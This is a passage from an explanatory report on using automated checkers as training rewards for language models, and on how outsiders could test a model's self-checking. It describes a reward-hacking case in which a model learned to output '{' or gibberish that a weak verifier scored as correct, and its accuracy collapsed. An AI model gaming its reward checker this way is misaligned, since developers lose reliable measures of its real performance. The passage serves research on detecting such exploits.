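If the developer also uses the checker's verdicts as a training reward, the model may learn to produce whatever the checker accepts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small verifier had done well on a fixed set of answers before it was used as the reward. After about 450 training steps, its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's verdicts. The model had learned to output a single symbol such as "{", or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. The model's real accuracy fell, and training eventually collapsed.

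Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the number. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, while a wrong approval that the model can learn to trigger can stop progress or ruin the model. The developer therefore has to test the checker again after training, on the trained model's own answers and with a different grader. Shao and colleagues, for example, found that DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher when it could revise its proofs up to seven times, but the verifier that gave those scores had also supplied the training reward.

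### What outsiders can test

Someone with ordinary paid access can test how well a model repairs planted errors. For Opus 4.7, a tester could put known bugs into a set of programs, ask the model to finish each one, and count how many bugs remain. The tester could then compare that result with a vote among several independent attempts that use the same total number of tokens. Hidden reasoning makes this harder because the tester can't see whether the model flagged a bug before fixing it, but the token bill still shows roughly what the attempt cost.

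Such a test could confirm that the model checks its work, but not that a layer does the checking. Finding and removing a component requires the weights, so for a closed model only the developer, or researchers it gives access to, can do this. The developer could also let outsiders turn the component off and see its verdict on each answer, without sharing the weights. They could then measure how often the component catches errors, how often it raises false alarms and what changes when it is off, although they would have to trust that the switch changes nothing else. Ghasemabadi and Niu released their code and models, so anyone can check Gnosis directly.
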